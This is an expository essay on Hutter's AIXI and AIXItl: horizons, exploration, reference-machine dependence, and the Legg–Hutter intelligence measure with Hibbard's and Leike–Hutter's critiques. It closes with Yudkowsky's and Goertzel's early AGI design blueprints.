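| 5 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.55 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 69.55 |

Pressing L before trying R is never better than trying R at once, because the agent learns nothing from L and, in world B, loses 0.4 with every delay.

AIXI does not need the exploration rule that designers often have to add to learning programs, such as choosing a random action one time in twenty, because its formula already includes the value of information. The max for the second cycle comes after the sum over the first percept, so the plan can depend on the reward R gave. If the agent had to fix all its presses in advance, it would never press R, because R gives less reward on average.

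Hutter concluded that most problems of balancing exploration against exploitation disappear if the horizon is long enough or the prior is general enough. This is true for the two buttons. But how willing the agent is to explore then depends heavily on the horizon, which the formula doesn't determine.

### What remains to be chosen

Hutter called AIXI "parameterless", but a user still has to choose the possible actions and percepts, the reference machine and the horizon.

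The choice of action and percept spaces matters least. Hutter suggested a large, simple space, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ bits, and expected it to introduce no bias. The choice can still make the task harder, since an agent that learns noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor must also learn to see and draw.

Hutter's claim in 2000 that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the reference machine turned out to be wrong. The invariance theorem makes such a claim reasonable for prediction, but according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), no similar guarantee is known for AIXI, and an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make it "misbehave drastically".

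The two buttons show how this can happen. The agent needs more than 1.5 × (weight of A ÷ weight of B) cycles for trying R to be worthwhile. If another reference machine needs ten more bits to describe world B and no more for world A, the weight of B is 1,024 times smaller, and the agent tries R only if more than 4,608 cycles remain. With twenty extra bits, the threshold is about 4.7 million cycles. If the horizon is shorter than the threshold, the agent never presses R and so never gets the data that would correct it.

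The choice of horizon worried Hutter most. If the agent will run for exactly m cycles, counting rewards up to cycle m is clearly right. But usually nobody knows m in advance, partly because people keep a machine running longer if it works well. Hutter discussed several alternatives.

One option is to discount later rewards by a constant factor γ per cycle, as if the agent had a probability γ of surviving each cycle. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 cycles. In the two-button example, the agent tries R if γ is more than 7/9. Discounting makes the infinite sum of rewards finite, which solves the mathematical problem, but someone still has to choose γ, so the timescale is still arbitrary.

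Another option is a horizon that grows with the agent's age. Hutter found this appealing because people of age k don't usually plan for much more than the next k years. He thought it would probably be adequate for all practical purposes, but he was uncomfortable building in such a limit from the start. By 2003 he preferred to weight the reward in cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function.

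An infinite horizon would avoid the choice, but under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" Hutter gives an example in which it makes an agent work forever and earn nothing. The agent receives a reward of 0 on each working day and 1 on each day of holiday, and after √l consecutive days of work it may take l days off. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the remaining 100 off. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days and then rest for 10,000. The longer it expects to live, the longer it should work first, so an agent that expects to live forever never stops working, and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result.

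An agent that knows μ makes the same mistake, so the universal prior is not the cause. Maximising the average reward per cycle doesn't help either, because rewards in the first million cycles have no effect on an average over infinitely many.

A very long finite horizon also has a drawback. The agent's predictions are reliable only when its past is much longer than the future it is predicting, and at the start of a long life the reverse is true. Hutter hoped that errors about the distant future would mostly cancel out. He suggested a horizon such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles and admitted that he didn't know whether the choice was a minor detail or a central problem. With that horizon, the agent in the two-button example would try R even if world B took 65,000 more bits to describe. It would be extremely thorough, but it could also spend an enormous amount of time on very unlikely possibilities.

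### Accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions

Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI, with the same limit on total error whatever actions it takes. Hutter pointed out that the convergence of ξ to μ does not guarantee that AIXI's actions approach those of an agent that knows μ. The theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI takes, while choosing an action also requires accurate predictions of what would follow the others.

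In the two-button example, this gap can be permanent. Suppose the agent is in world B and always looks four cycles ahead. Trying R is never worth it over four cycles, so the agent presses L every time and correctly predicts a payment of 0.6 each time. After a million cycles, it has earned 400,000 less than it could have, and world B still has weight 1/4 because both worlds produce the same percepts when the agent presses L.

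Hutter was somewhat encouraged by the theory of prediction, where he had proved good bounds on the number of errors despite the same gap. The parallel is not close, because a player in the two-coin game sees how the coins fell and so learns what every guess would have earned, whereas pressing L reveals nothing about R. Hutter did identify a class of environments, which he called *uniform*, where accuracy about the chosen action carries over to the alternatives. In these environments, AIXI's actions approach the best ones if its horizon is limited, but he noted that some relevant environments are not uniform. He therefore said that he expected AIXI to be optimal but had not proved it. Later work found serious limits to its optimality.

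### From AIXI to AIXItl

AIXI's actions depend on ξ, so no program can compute them exactly. A program can only produce guesses that eventually, but extremely slowly, settle on the right action.

Hutter considered the natural remedy of limiting the worlds in ξ to programs that are at most l bits long and run within time t, but rejected it because the agent would still have to search the whole tree of futures in every cycle. In chess, it would be guaranteed to beat only players that also search every line of play to their horizon, and such players are very poor when given a reasonable amount of time.

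Hutter's solution was to search through policies instead of worlds. If some program of at most l bits can act intelligently using at most time t per cycle, a machine that runs all programs of up to l bits will run that one too. He compared this to monkeys at typewriters eventually producing Shakespeare. The hard part is identifying which program has suggested the best action.

AIXItl requires each policy to output a rating of its own expected future reward, as measured by ξ, along with its action. A bad policy could be selected every time by outputting an enormous rating, so AIXItl accepts only policies with a mathematical proof that their ratings never exceed this expected reward, whatever happens.

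1. Write out every string of a chosen length, and check whether it is a valid proof that some policy never overrates itself. Keep the policies that have such a proof.
2. Discard the policies that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining policies on the past. Any policy that takes longer than t gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action suggested by the policy with the highest rating.
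5. Receive the percept and return to step 3.

In the two-button example with five cycles left, always pressing L is worth 3 and trying R first is worth 3.05. Always pressing R is worth only 1.25, so if a policy that does this outputs a rating of 4, no proof can support that rating and AIXItl rejects the policy. AIXItl selects a policy that tries R first and outputs a rating of 3.05. But if the only policy that tries R first has a provable rating of at most 2.9, AIXItl presses L.

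Useful ratings of this kind exist because a program can approximate the expected reward under ξ from below, as it can with ξ itself. If rewards are never negative, worlds the program has not yet run can only raise the total. Given enough time, the rating can come as close as desired to the true value.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any policy within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem follows from the construction, since AIXItl always picks the highest rating. It concerns provable ratings under ξ and doesn't guarantee more reward in the agent's actual environment. AIXItl also isn't in the class of policies it matches or beats, because it takes far longer than t to choose an action.

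A different policy may win in each cycle, so each policy must be able to take over from another. Hutter noted that chess players often find it hard to continue someone else's game, and that it is usually better to change players between games.

### The cost, and whether it matters

Each cycle takes time of order t · 2^l, because there are about 2^l policies to run. For l = 100, this is about 1.27 × 10³⁰ policies. If each takes a millisecond and a computer can run a billion of them at once, choosing a single action takes about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only about as long as twelve characters of text. For programs of one kilobyte, the number of policies has more than 2,400 digits.

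The search for proofs takes additional time. It happens only once, but it takes time of order p² · 2^p for proofs of p bits, and a proof about a policy is normally much longer than the policy. Hutter expected this search to take longer than all the cycles in any realistic lifetime combined.

Goertzel doubted AIXItl on the AGI mailing list because of the computation it requires. Hutter proved that AIXItl is as good as any program of limited length up to a "constant factor". The objection in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* is that this factor includes all the work of trying every other program before finding the best one. The more optimistic list member was counting on a small exponent, which cannot work for AIXItl as Hutter defined it. An exponent of 40 gives a factor of about a trillion, which a large computer could manage, but it limits programs to 40 bits, or five characters. The list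 member's estimate makes sense only for a much cleverer search method.

Hutter had already conceded most of this in 2000. He called the factor 2^l unreasonably large and wrote that he seemed to have moved the AI problem to a different level without solving it. He defended the work by saying he had "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions". In the later chapter he argued that this was an achievement, because unlimited computing power doesn't make AI trivial. Someone must still state the problem precisely, and AIXI is a proposal for how to do that. With an infinitely fast computer, perfect chess would be easy because the rules define winning exactly, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not be, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to start on them.

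Hutter considered it one of his key insights that a theory can treat the amount of experience an agent needs separately from the amount of computing. He gave the example of a message encrypted with RSA. Reading it without the key requires finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The instructions for doing so are short, so AIXI, which ignores computing time, could learn to decrypt from very little experience, even though carrying them out is slow.

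Goertzel and Hutter were answering different questions. Being impossible to run does not weaken AIXI as a definition of the goal, but Goertzel was right that AIXItl is hopeless as a plan for building a machine. The word "mere" is hard to defend, since those computational questions include nearly everything that makes intelligence difficult for a real machine. Hutter expected that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality would be very difficult. He later found a method that avoids it but requires an even larger one-off computation. He hoped that AIXItl might run on toy problems, because researchers had successfully used Levin search, an older method with the same exponential factor. Practical approximations to AIXI eventually followed.

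### A game that AIXItl might never learn

Critics have asked whether AIXItl would behave sensibly even on a computer fast enough to run it. Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge involves a copy of the agent. The essay *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a simpler game with no other agent.

The game uses SHA-512, a standard *hash function*, which turns any input into a 512-bit string. Computing the hash of an input is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular hash. In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string h and presses button 0 or button 1. After either choice, the player sees a secret 256-bit string s whose hash is h. Button 1 also pays a dollar. A person would soon ignore the strings and press 1 every time.

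AIXI should do well. After a few rounds, the simplest programs that fit the past pick a random s, show its hash, pay a dollar for pressing button 1 and then reveal s. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can check that the latest h is the hash of some s.

AIXItl's policies have to choose before they see s, and they cannot find s within time t. At most one 512-bit string in 2²⁵⁶ is the hash of a 256-bit string. A policy that assumed the new h was a hash would overrate itself whenever it was not, so it could not have the required proof and AIXItl would drop it. The remaining policies can base their ratings only on worlds in which the latest h is an ordinary random string, unlike all the earlier ones. In some of those worlds, the payment rule changes in the same round and button 0 pays from then on. The past rounds are no evidence against such a change, because they all had real hashes.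 If the reference machine happens to give these worlds shorter programs, AIXItl will press 0. In the next round it faces the same problem with a new h, so it may go on pressing 0 forever.

One commenter replied that the hashes have nothing to do with the payments, and that if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail if h and s were random noise. The essay's author answered that AIXItl treats a string it cannot prove to be a hash just like one it knows is not a hash, and that a player who knew the string was not a hash would have reason to think the game had changed. The author is right, because if the strings are noise, one simple program covers every round, including the present one, so the past payments count as evidence. But if they are hashes, the worlds that a policy can use in its rating have to treat the present round as an exception.

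But the argument still depends on an odd reference machine. A program in which the payment rule changes is normally a few bits longer than one that keeps the old rule, because it needs an extra instruction for the change. On most machines AIXItl would therefore press 1. The objection still holds in one respect, because AIXItl's preference for 1 would rest on those few bits and would be no stronger after a million rounds than after ten.

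The essay also overlooks how thorough AIXItl's search is. AIXItl runs every policy of up to l bits that has a suitable proof, which takes far too much computation to be useful in practice. If l is at least 256 bits more than a policy needs to play the game and compute hashes, then for every possible s there is a policy with that s written into it. Such a policy can compute the hash of its own s, compare it with h, and rate itself zero if they differ. Proving that it never overrates itself should be no harder than for other policies, because it checks before making any claim. In each round, one of these policies contains the right s. It can count the simple worlds that the others had to leave out, so it gives itself a far higher rating and presses 1.

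The objection returns if the secrets are random strings longer than l, with a suitable hash function, because no policy can then contain a secret. Someone could design such a game for any fixed l and t. It would exploit a weakness Hutter had listed in his first report: AIXItl selects policies that can justify their ratings over policies that merely act well. Hutter doubted that a complex policy could act well without some kind of justification, but he accepted that this justification might not be convertible into a provable rating. A person who has seen a thousand hashes in a row has an excellent reason to expect another, but that reason is not the proof AIXItl requires.

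## Intelligence as average success across all computable environments

In 2000 Hutter described AIXI as the most intelligent system possible, which required a way to compare agents without looking at how they work. He called one policy at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible past, its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high. Legg and Hutter later turned this ranking into a single number, now known as Legg–Hutter intelligence.

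Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, which variously stressed good judgement, learning from experience and solving new problems. In most of these definitions, an individual tries to reach some goal in surroundings it doesn't fully know. Legg and Hutter summed this up by defining intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many environments.

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its performance. Memory, planning and abstract reasoning count only through their effect on performance, as would any ability that humans lack. The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't count. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. AIXI can therefore qualify as intelligent even though no computer can run it, but it cannot qualify under Wang's definition.

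The philosopher Ned Block had objected to such tests by imagining a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table and passes for human. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't care how it does so. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a long enough finite table of AIXI's first moves scores as close to AIXI as one likes. Anyone who thinks a table cannot be intelligent therefore has to reject the measure. A defender of the measure could reply that filling in the table would take all the intelligence it seems to lack.

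### A score for every policy

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. To avoid choosing a horizon, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. How much a late reward is worth is then part of each environment.

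Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Ockham's razor. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins a note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who has noticed the pattern says yes to the thirteenth and dies, while one not intelligent enough to notice it may survive. Legg and Hutter still consider the first player more intelligent, because yes was the best choice given what the player knew. They therefore want a test that rewards the use of Ockham's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a basis for the measure.

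To see how much the weights matter, suppose there are only three environments, each with a left button, a right button and ten presses. Each successful press gives a reward of 0.1. A press succeeds in the first environment if it is on the left button, in the second if it is on the right button, and in the third if it differs from the previous press. The environments take 2, 3 and 4 bits to describe, respectively.

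One policy alternates between the buttons, starting with left. The other, which learns from its rewards, presses left first and keeps pressing left if that earns a reward. Otherwise, it presses right twice. If both presses earn rewards, it keeps pressing right, and if only the first does, it alternates from then on.

| Environment | Weight | Reward for alternating | Reward for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
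| Left pays | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right pays | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **0.244** | **0.4125** |

Alternating is better in the third environment, but this adds little to its score because that environment's weight is so small. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would get a very low score because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so they think some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

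Nobody can compute the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing an agent in many randomly sampled environments, and Legg and Veness worked on turning the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). A usable test already existed for prediction alone. In Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, and a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity measures the difficulty of each question.

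### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI has the highest possible score, but this follows directly from the definitions. The universal prior ξ is a weighted average of environments, so a policy's expected reward under ξ is the weighted average of its expected rewards in all of them. That average is the Legg–Hutter score, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it. The match is exact only if the agent and the measure cover the same set of environments. If the three environments above were the only ones, AIXI would follow the learning policy, because no other policy scores more than 0.4125.

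Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the connection is no coincidence. They derived the measure from Hutter's 2000 ranking, which he had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's coming first is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Such evidence would have to come from a different standard, which Hutter looked for from the beginning.

### What Hutter expected and what he proved

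In December 2000 Hutter called an agent *universally optimal* if no program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. His "main claim" was that he expected AIXI to meet this standard. He said the theory's major challenge was proving rigorous bounds on reward.

He already knew that no such bound could depend on K(μ) alone, as the bound on total prediction error does, and he gave two examples. In one, the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. Two versions of this world differ only in which action leads to heaven. Both are very simple, but whatever the agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of them, where its loss grows with its lifetime.

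In the other example, exactly one of N actions is rewarded, and the agent has to find it by trial and error. In the worst case, it makes N − 1 mistakes. If the right action is a 20-bit code, that is about a million mistakes. A predictor would make roughly 20 mistakes on a sequence that also takes about 20 bits to describe.

These examples limit every possible agent, so Hutter didn't regard them as a defect of AIXI. He proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, so that the first step into hell would be a single mistake. He then claimed that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance", which allowed for exceptions.

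Two years later, Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every weight is positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest. Hutter also proved a stronger property, *balanced Pareto optimality*, which means that any other policy loses at least as much weighted reward in some environments as it gains over AIXI in others. In the three-environment example, alternating instead of learning gains 0.006 in weighted reward and loses 0.175. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score.

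A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in each of them as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, so is a Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class. Suppose a policy's reward falls short of the best possible by Δ, averaged over the class using the prior's weights. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of reward, so its own average shortfall is at most Δ. No shortfall can be negative, so in an environment with weight w the agent falls short by at most Δ/w. If the policy is self-optimising, Δ approaches zero as the lifetime grows, and so does Δ/w.

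The theorem applies to many standard learning problems, in particular those where no mistake is permanent. It doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because that class includes both versions of heaven and hell, and no policy is self-optimising for it. Legg and Hutter nevertheless wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in prediction problems and in bandit problems, where an agent chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. But Hutter had proved this for agents whose prior covers only the class in question, and it turned out to matter that AIXI's prior covers every computable environment.

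### How a bad reference machine can mislead AIXI

In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish, by making any deviation appear too risky. One example is the policy of always playing the first of two slot machines. Leike and Hutter construct a world that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent deviates, its rewards are 0 forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary prior by ε/2, where ε is small.

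While the agent obeys, the disaster world and the ordinary prior predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the disaster world keeps a probability of about 99%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward from disobeying is at most 1/101 per cycle, even if disobeying led to perfect rewards in every other world. The agent will therefore obey as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. For example, it could spend its whole life playing a slot machine that gives a reward of 0.05 and never try the one beside it that gives 0.9.

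The same construction can make AIXI fail at prediction. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing, and AIXI would keep following it. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI predicts well again because a later disaster no longer affects its choices.

The harmful machine can be fairly similar to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run any program written for the original machine with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A 7-bit penalty causes a predictor to make only a few more mistakes, but AIXI may never recover from it.

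In a second construction, AIXI has two possible actions and lives for m cycles. Each environment program starts with m extra bits, one for each cycle, and a 1 swaps the two actions in that cycle. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so learning whether the actions were swapped in one cycle reveals nothing about the next. Every action therefore looks equally good, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the machine that runs these programs unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m cycles.

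### AIXI with a very low score

The disaster world can also ruin AIXI's Legg–Hutter score. The lowest possible score is slightly above zero because some environments reward every agent, and some computable policies come arbitrarily close to that minimum. Leike and Hutter choose one of these policies and make AIXI expect disaster if it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as its actions make a difference to the score, so it scores near the minimum on a measure based on an ordinary reference machine.

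Another approach keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0 and every agent that starts differently scores almost 1. With a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is guaranteed to be the most intelligent agent only if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure.

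Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. In the three-environment example, always pressing left earns 1, 0 and 0, while the learning policy earns 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The learning policy is never worse and sometimes better, so always pressing left is not Pareto optimal among these three. But the full class also contains an environment where always pressing left does better than the learning policy: the first left press gives no reward, a second left press brings the highest reward from then on, and pressing right instead ends all reward.

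The general proof uses the same method. Wherever two policies first act differently, some environment rewards one policy's choice forever and punishes the other's. This environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

| Claim about AIXI | Status |
|---|---|
| It has the highest Legg–Hutter score | True if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine |
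| It is Pareto optimal | True, but so is every other policy |
| It is self-optimising | True of Bayesian agents for some restricted classes; impossible for the class of all computable environments |
| Its expected future reward always approaches the best possible | Impossible for any policy across all computable environments |
| The same, but only on average over time | False for AIXI; true for a modified agent called BayesExp |
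| It learns to predict how much reward its own policy will earn | True in the long run |

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian agent and succeeds with any reference machine. However, it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard it meets is also strange, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap, where no action makes any difference and every action is therefore optimal. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard for general agents would be.

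*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results". It also attributes AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment to bad priors, although no choice of prior would make such convergence possible.

### Hibbard's objection and the search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure needs an explicit restriction on the machine. He designed a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces an environment of his choice, while the programs for all other environments start with a long string of zeros. With ten zeros,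 the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2 and the others have a combined weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment.

This is enough to reverse the ranking in the three-environment example. If the switching environment takes 1 bit to describe and the other two take 5 and 6, alternating scores 0.473 and learning scores 0.445.

Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should count for more. Solomonoff induction uses programs as possible explanations of the data and favours the shorter ones that fit, whereas the Legg–Hutter measure uses programs as test environments, and longer programs tend to produce harder tests. Legg and Hutter had noted that complexity and difficulty can differ, since a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This only partly answers the objection,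 because the total weight must be finite. The weights of ever more complex environments must therefore shrink towards zero, and a finite number of environments always determines nearly the whole score.

Weighting environments equally does not work either. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. For every environment that gives a certain reward at a certain point, there is another that differs only in the reward it gives there. These differences cancel out, so every agent gets the same score. Across such a collection of environments, the past contains no information about the future, so learning is useless. A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour environments with some regularity, and whoever defines the measure has to choose which kind.

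Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. This also involves a choice, but a deliberate one that makes the test worlds more like the physical world.

Markus Müller looked for a non-arbitrary way to choose the universal machine. Universal machines differ in how easily others can imitate them. Müller treated short imitation programs as more probable than long ones and looked for a stable distribution over machines, which would have shown which ones are most natural. No such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter considered accepting only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but they point out that someone then has to choose the standard machine. This test might also accept a machine that makes AIXI expect disaster from any action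 except pressing left. By Leike and Hutter's own figures, the disaster machine needs only a few bits to imitate the original, and the program for the reverse direction is short if the enforced policy is simple.

### AIXI as an upper bound in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to describe how far AI could develop beyond human level. Legg and Hutter are co-authors, as is Laurent Orseau, who showed in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. On the paper's scale, AGI is roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The scale ends at AIXI, which real systems can approach but never reach.

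Genewein and colleagues do not calculate a score for any system, and they say their use of the measure is "not literal". They take from it the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree and has an upper limit. They also explain that, because AIXI is a method of learning, a fair comparison would match a trained language model with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system may still do better on a particular set of tests, but they argue that AIXI must eventually win as the set grows to include all computable tasks.

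Their statement of AIXI's optimality is consistent with the 2015 results. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior, though other agents can earn more in some environments. This limit applies to the average over possible environments, not to how well a machine could do in the actual one. Hutter had noted in 2002 that a policy based on a better estimate of the true environment would outperform AIXI there.

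Genewein and colleagues are less convincing when they write that AIXI balances exploration and exploitation automatically. AIXI explores when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, and the disaster world shows that this can fail badly. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. But more data might not help an agent whose prior makes disaster almost certain after any action it has never tried.

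## Intelligence as an organised set of faculties in the blueprints of 1998 to 2002

The Legg–Hutter score ranks finished agents, but an engineer who wants to build one also needs to know what to put in it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compared this problem to building a bicycle. Quantum electrodynamics applies to every atom in a bicycle, but it doesn't specify which atoms to use or where to put them. Yudkowsky thought AI suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. Project after project had treated a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, as the key to everything else.

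His examples were older methods such as theorem provers and neural networks, but the complaint applies at least as much to AIXI, since its formula gives no practical way to find a good action. In his chapter of the book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, Wang followed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in wanting a working definition of intelligence to be exact, simple, close to ordinary usage and *fruitful*, meaning that it should help researchers decide what to assume and what to ignore. Hutter's definition is exact, but it gives little guidance to someone building a system.

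### From code to deliberation

Yudkowsky described intelligence as "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems". Many of these subsystems serve each other and have no outside task of their own. The heart similarly supplies the rest of the body with oxygen and does not chase prey itself, yet a person without one would die, not just move more slowly.

Yudkowsky had already written two blueprints, "Coding a Transhuman AI" and "General Intelligence and Seed AI". In a mailing-list message of October 2000, he mentioned that Goertzel had read version 2.2 of the first, and that he was waiting to read Webmind's newly released design documents. The 2002 design has five levels, each dependent on the one below.

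| Level | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the basic computing, as neurons do in a brain | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Find features in incoming data, and produce mental images | Programmers write most of it |
| Concepts | Store a similarity among experiences as a reusable pattern | The system learns them |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts, as a sentence does, to build or change a mental image | The system makes each one for the occasion |
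| Deliberation | Uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan and design | The system's thoughts produce it |

To show the levels at work, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. The words call up two concepts. A remembered triangle has a colour and a line width as well as a shape, but some process selects the shape as relevant and applies it to the bulb. This causes a conflict, because triangles are flat and bulbs are not. In Yudkowsky's mind, the triangle became a pyramid. A glass pyramid has sharp edges, and people learn early that sharp glass cuts, so this caused another conflict and the edges became rounded. All this took less than a second. The picture might be one step in deliberating about how to manufacture such a bulb.

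Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, since people are poor observers of their own thinking. He hypothesised that the visual system can run in reverse. Normally it detects simple features such as edges and combines them into objects. To imagine something, it would start from the object and work down to the details, checking for conflicts at each layer. The anatomy is compatible with this. In cats, about ten million nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it, and about one million run forward. But neuroscientists had several competing explanations for the backward fibres.

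Yudkowsky also thought that a modality should detect what stays the same when conditions change. He based this on the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. The light that natural surfaces reflect varies in about five to seven independent ways, but the human eye has only three colour channels, so some surfaces that differ look the same. Daylight, however, varies in only three ways, from darker to brighter, bluer to yellower and greener to redder. Three channels are therefore just enough to correct for the lighting, so a leaf looks the same green at noon and at sunset.

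Concepts, by contrast, have to be learned, and the number five shows why he thought so. The system remembers one group of five things. To test a new group, it pairs each remembered thing with a new one and never uses anything twice. If nothing is left over on either side, the new group also has five members. A programmer could easily write a counter for billiard balls instead. But that counter would not work for groups of balls, for sounds or for the system's own thoughts unless the programmer had planned for each of these. The system can also adapt a procedure it has built itself. If it ignores leftovers in the new group, it has a test for "five or more", and if it ignores leftovers in the remembered group, it has one for "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky's text has these two the wrong way round.)

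He wanted to teach such concepts through a series of small tasks in a simulated world. For example, the system might have to divide nine pegs among three rooms with four, three and two holes before it could try any of them. Later it would have to pick the group of five from several options, ten times in a row. He warned that the system could pass for the wrong reason, by learning to recognise "things that take about 20 milliseconds to process". Psychologists had made a similar mistake with infants. In one experiment, babies seemed to notice the number of objects but turned out to be noticing the total length of the objects' outlines.

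### One network and many processes

Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". Goertzel and Pennachin's account of Novamente mentions work up to 2004, so it describes a somewhat later design than the other blueprints do. Novamente stores all its knowledge in one network of nodes and links. A node can represent a concept, a word the system has read, a goal or a small program. Each node and link has a *truth value*, which contains a probability and the amount of evidence for it, and an *attention value*, which determines how much memory and processor time it gets.

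Programs called MindAgents take turns working on this network. One draws logical inferences, another groups similar nodes into new concepts, a third evolves small programs by variation and selection, and a fourth updates the attention values. They cooperate by changing the same nodes and links.

Suppose the system has recorded a loose association between New York and immigration. When New York becomes important, some of its attention spreads to immigration. The inference agent also uses the association as a sign that the pair may be worth examining. If it then finds that people who live in New York are often immigrants, it adds a logical link with a probability, which other agents can use when their turn comes. Groups of nodes that are often active together form *maps* without anyone programming them. Goertzel and Pennachin expected much of the system's knowledge, and eventually its sense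 of itself, to take this form.

Webmind, the earlier system, used a similar network but made every node an independent program. A moderately large Webmind contained millions of these programs, and its developers found it very hard to tune. Novamente needs only hundreds of MindAgents. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, this made it about a thousand times faster and cut its memory use about a hundredfold.

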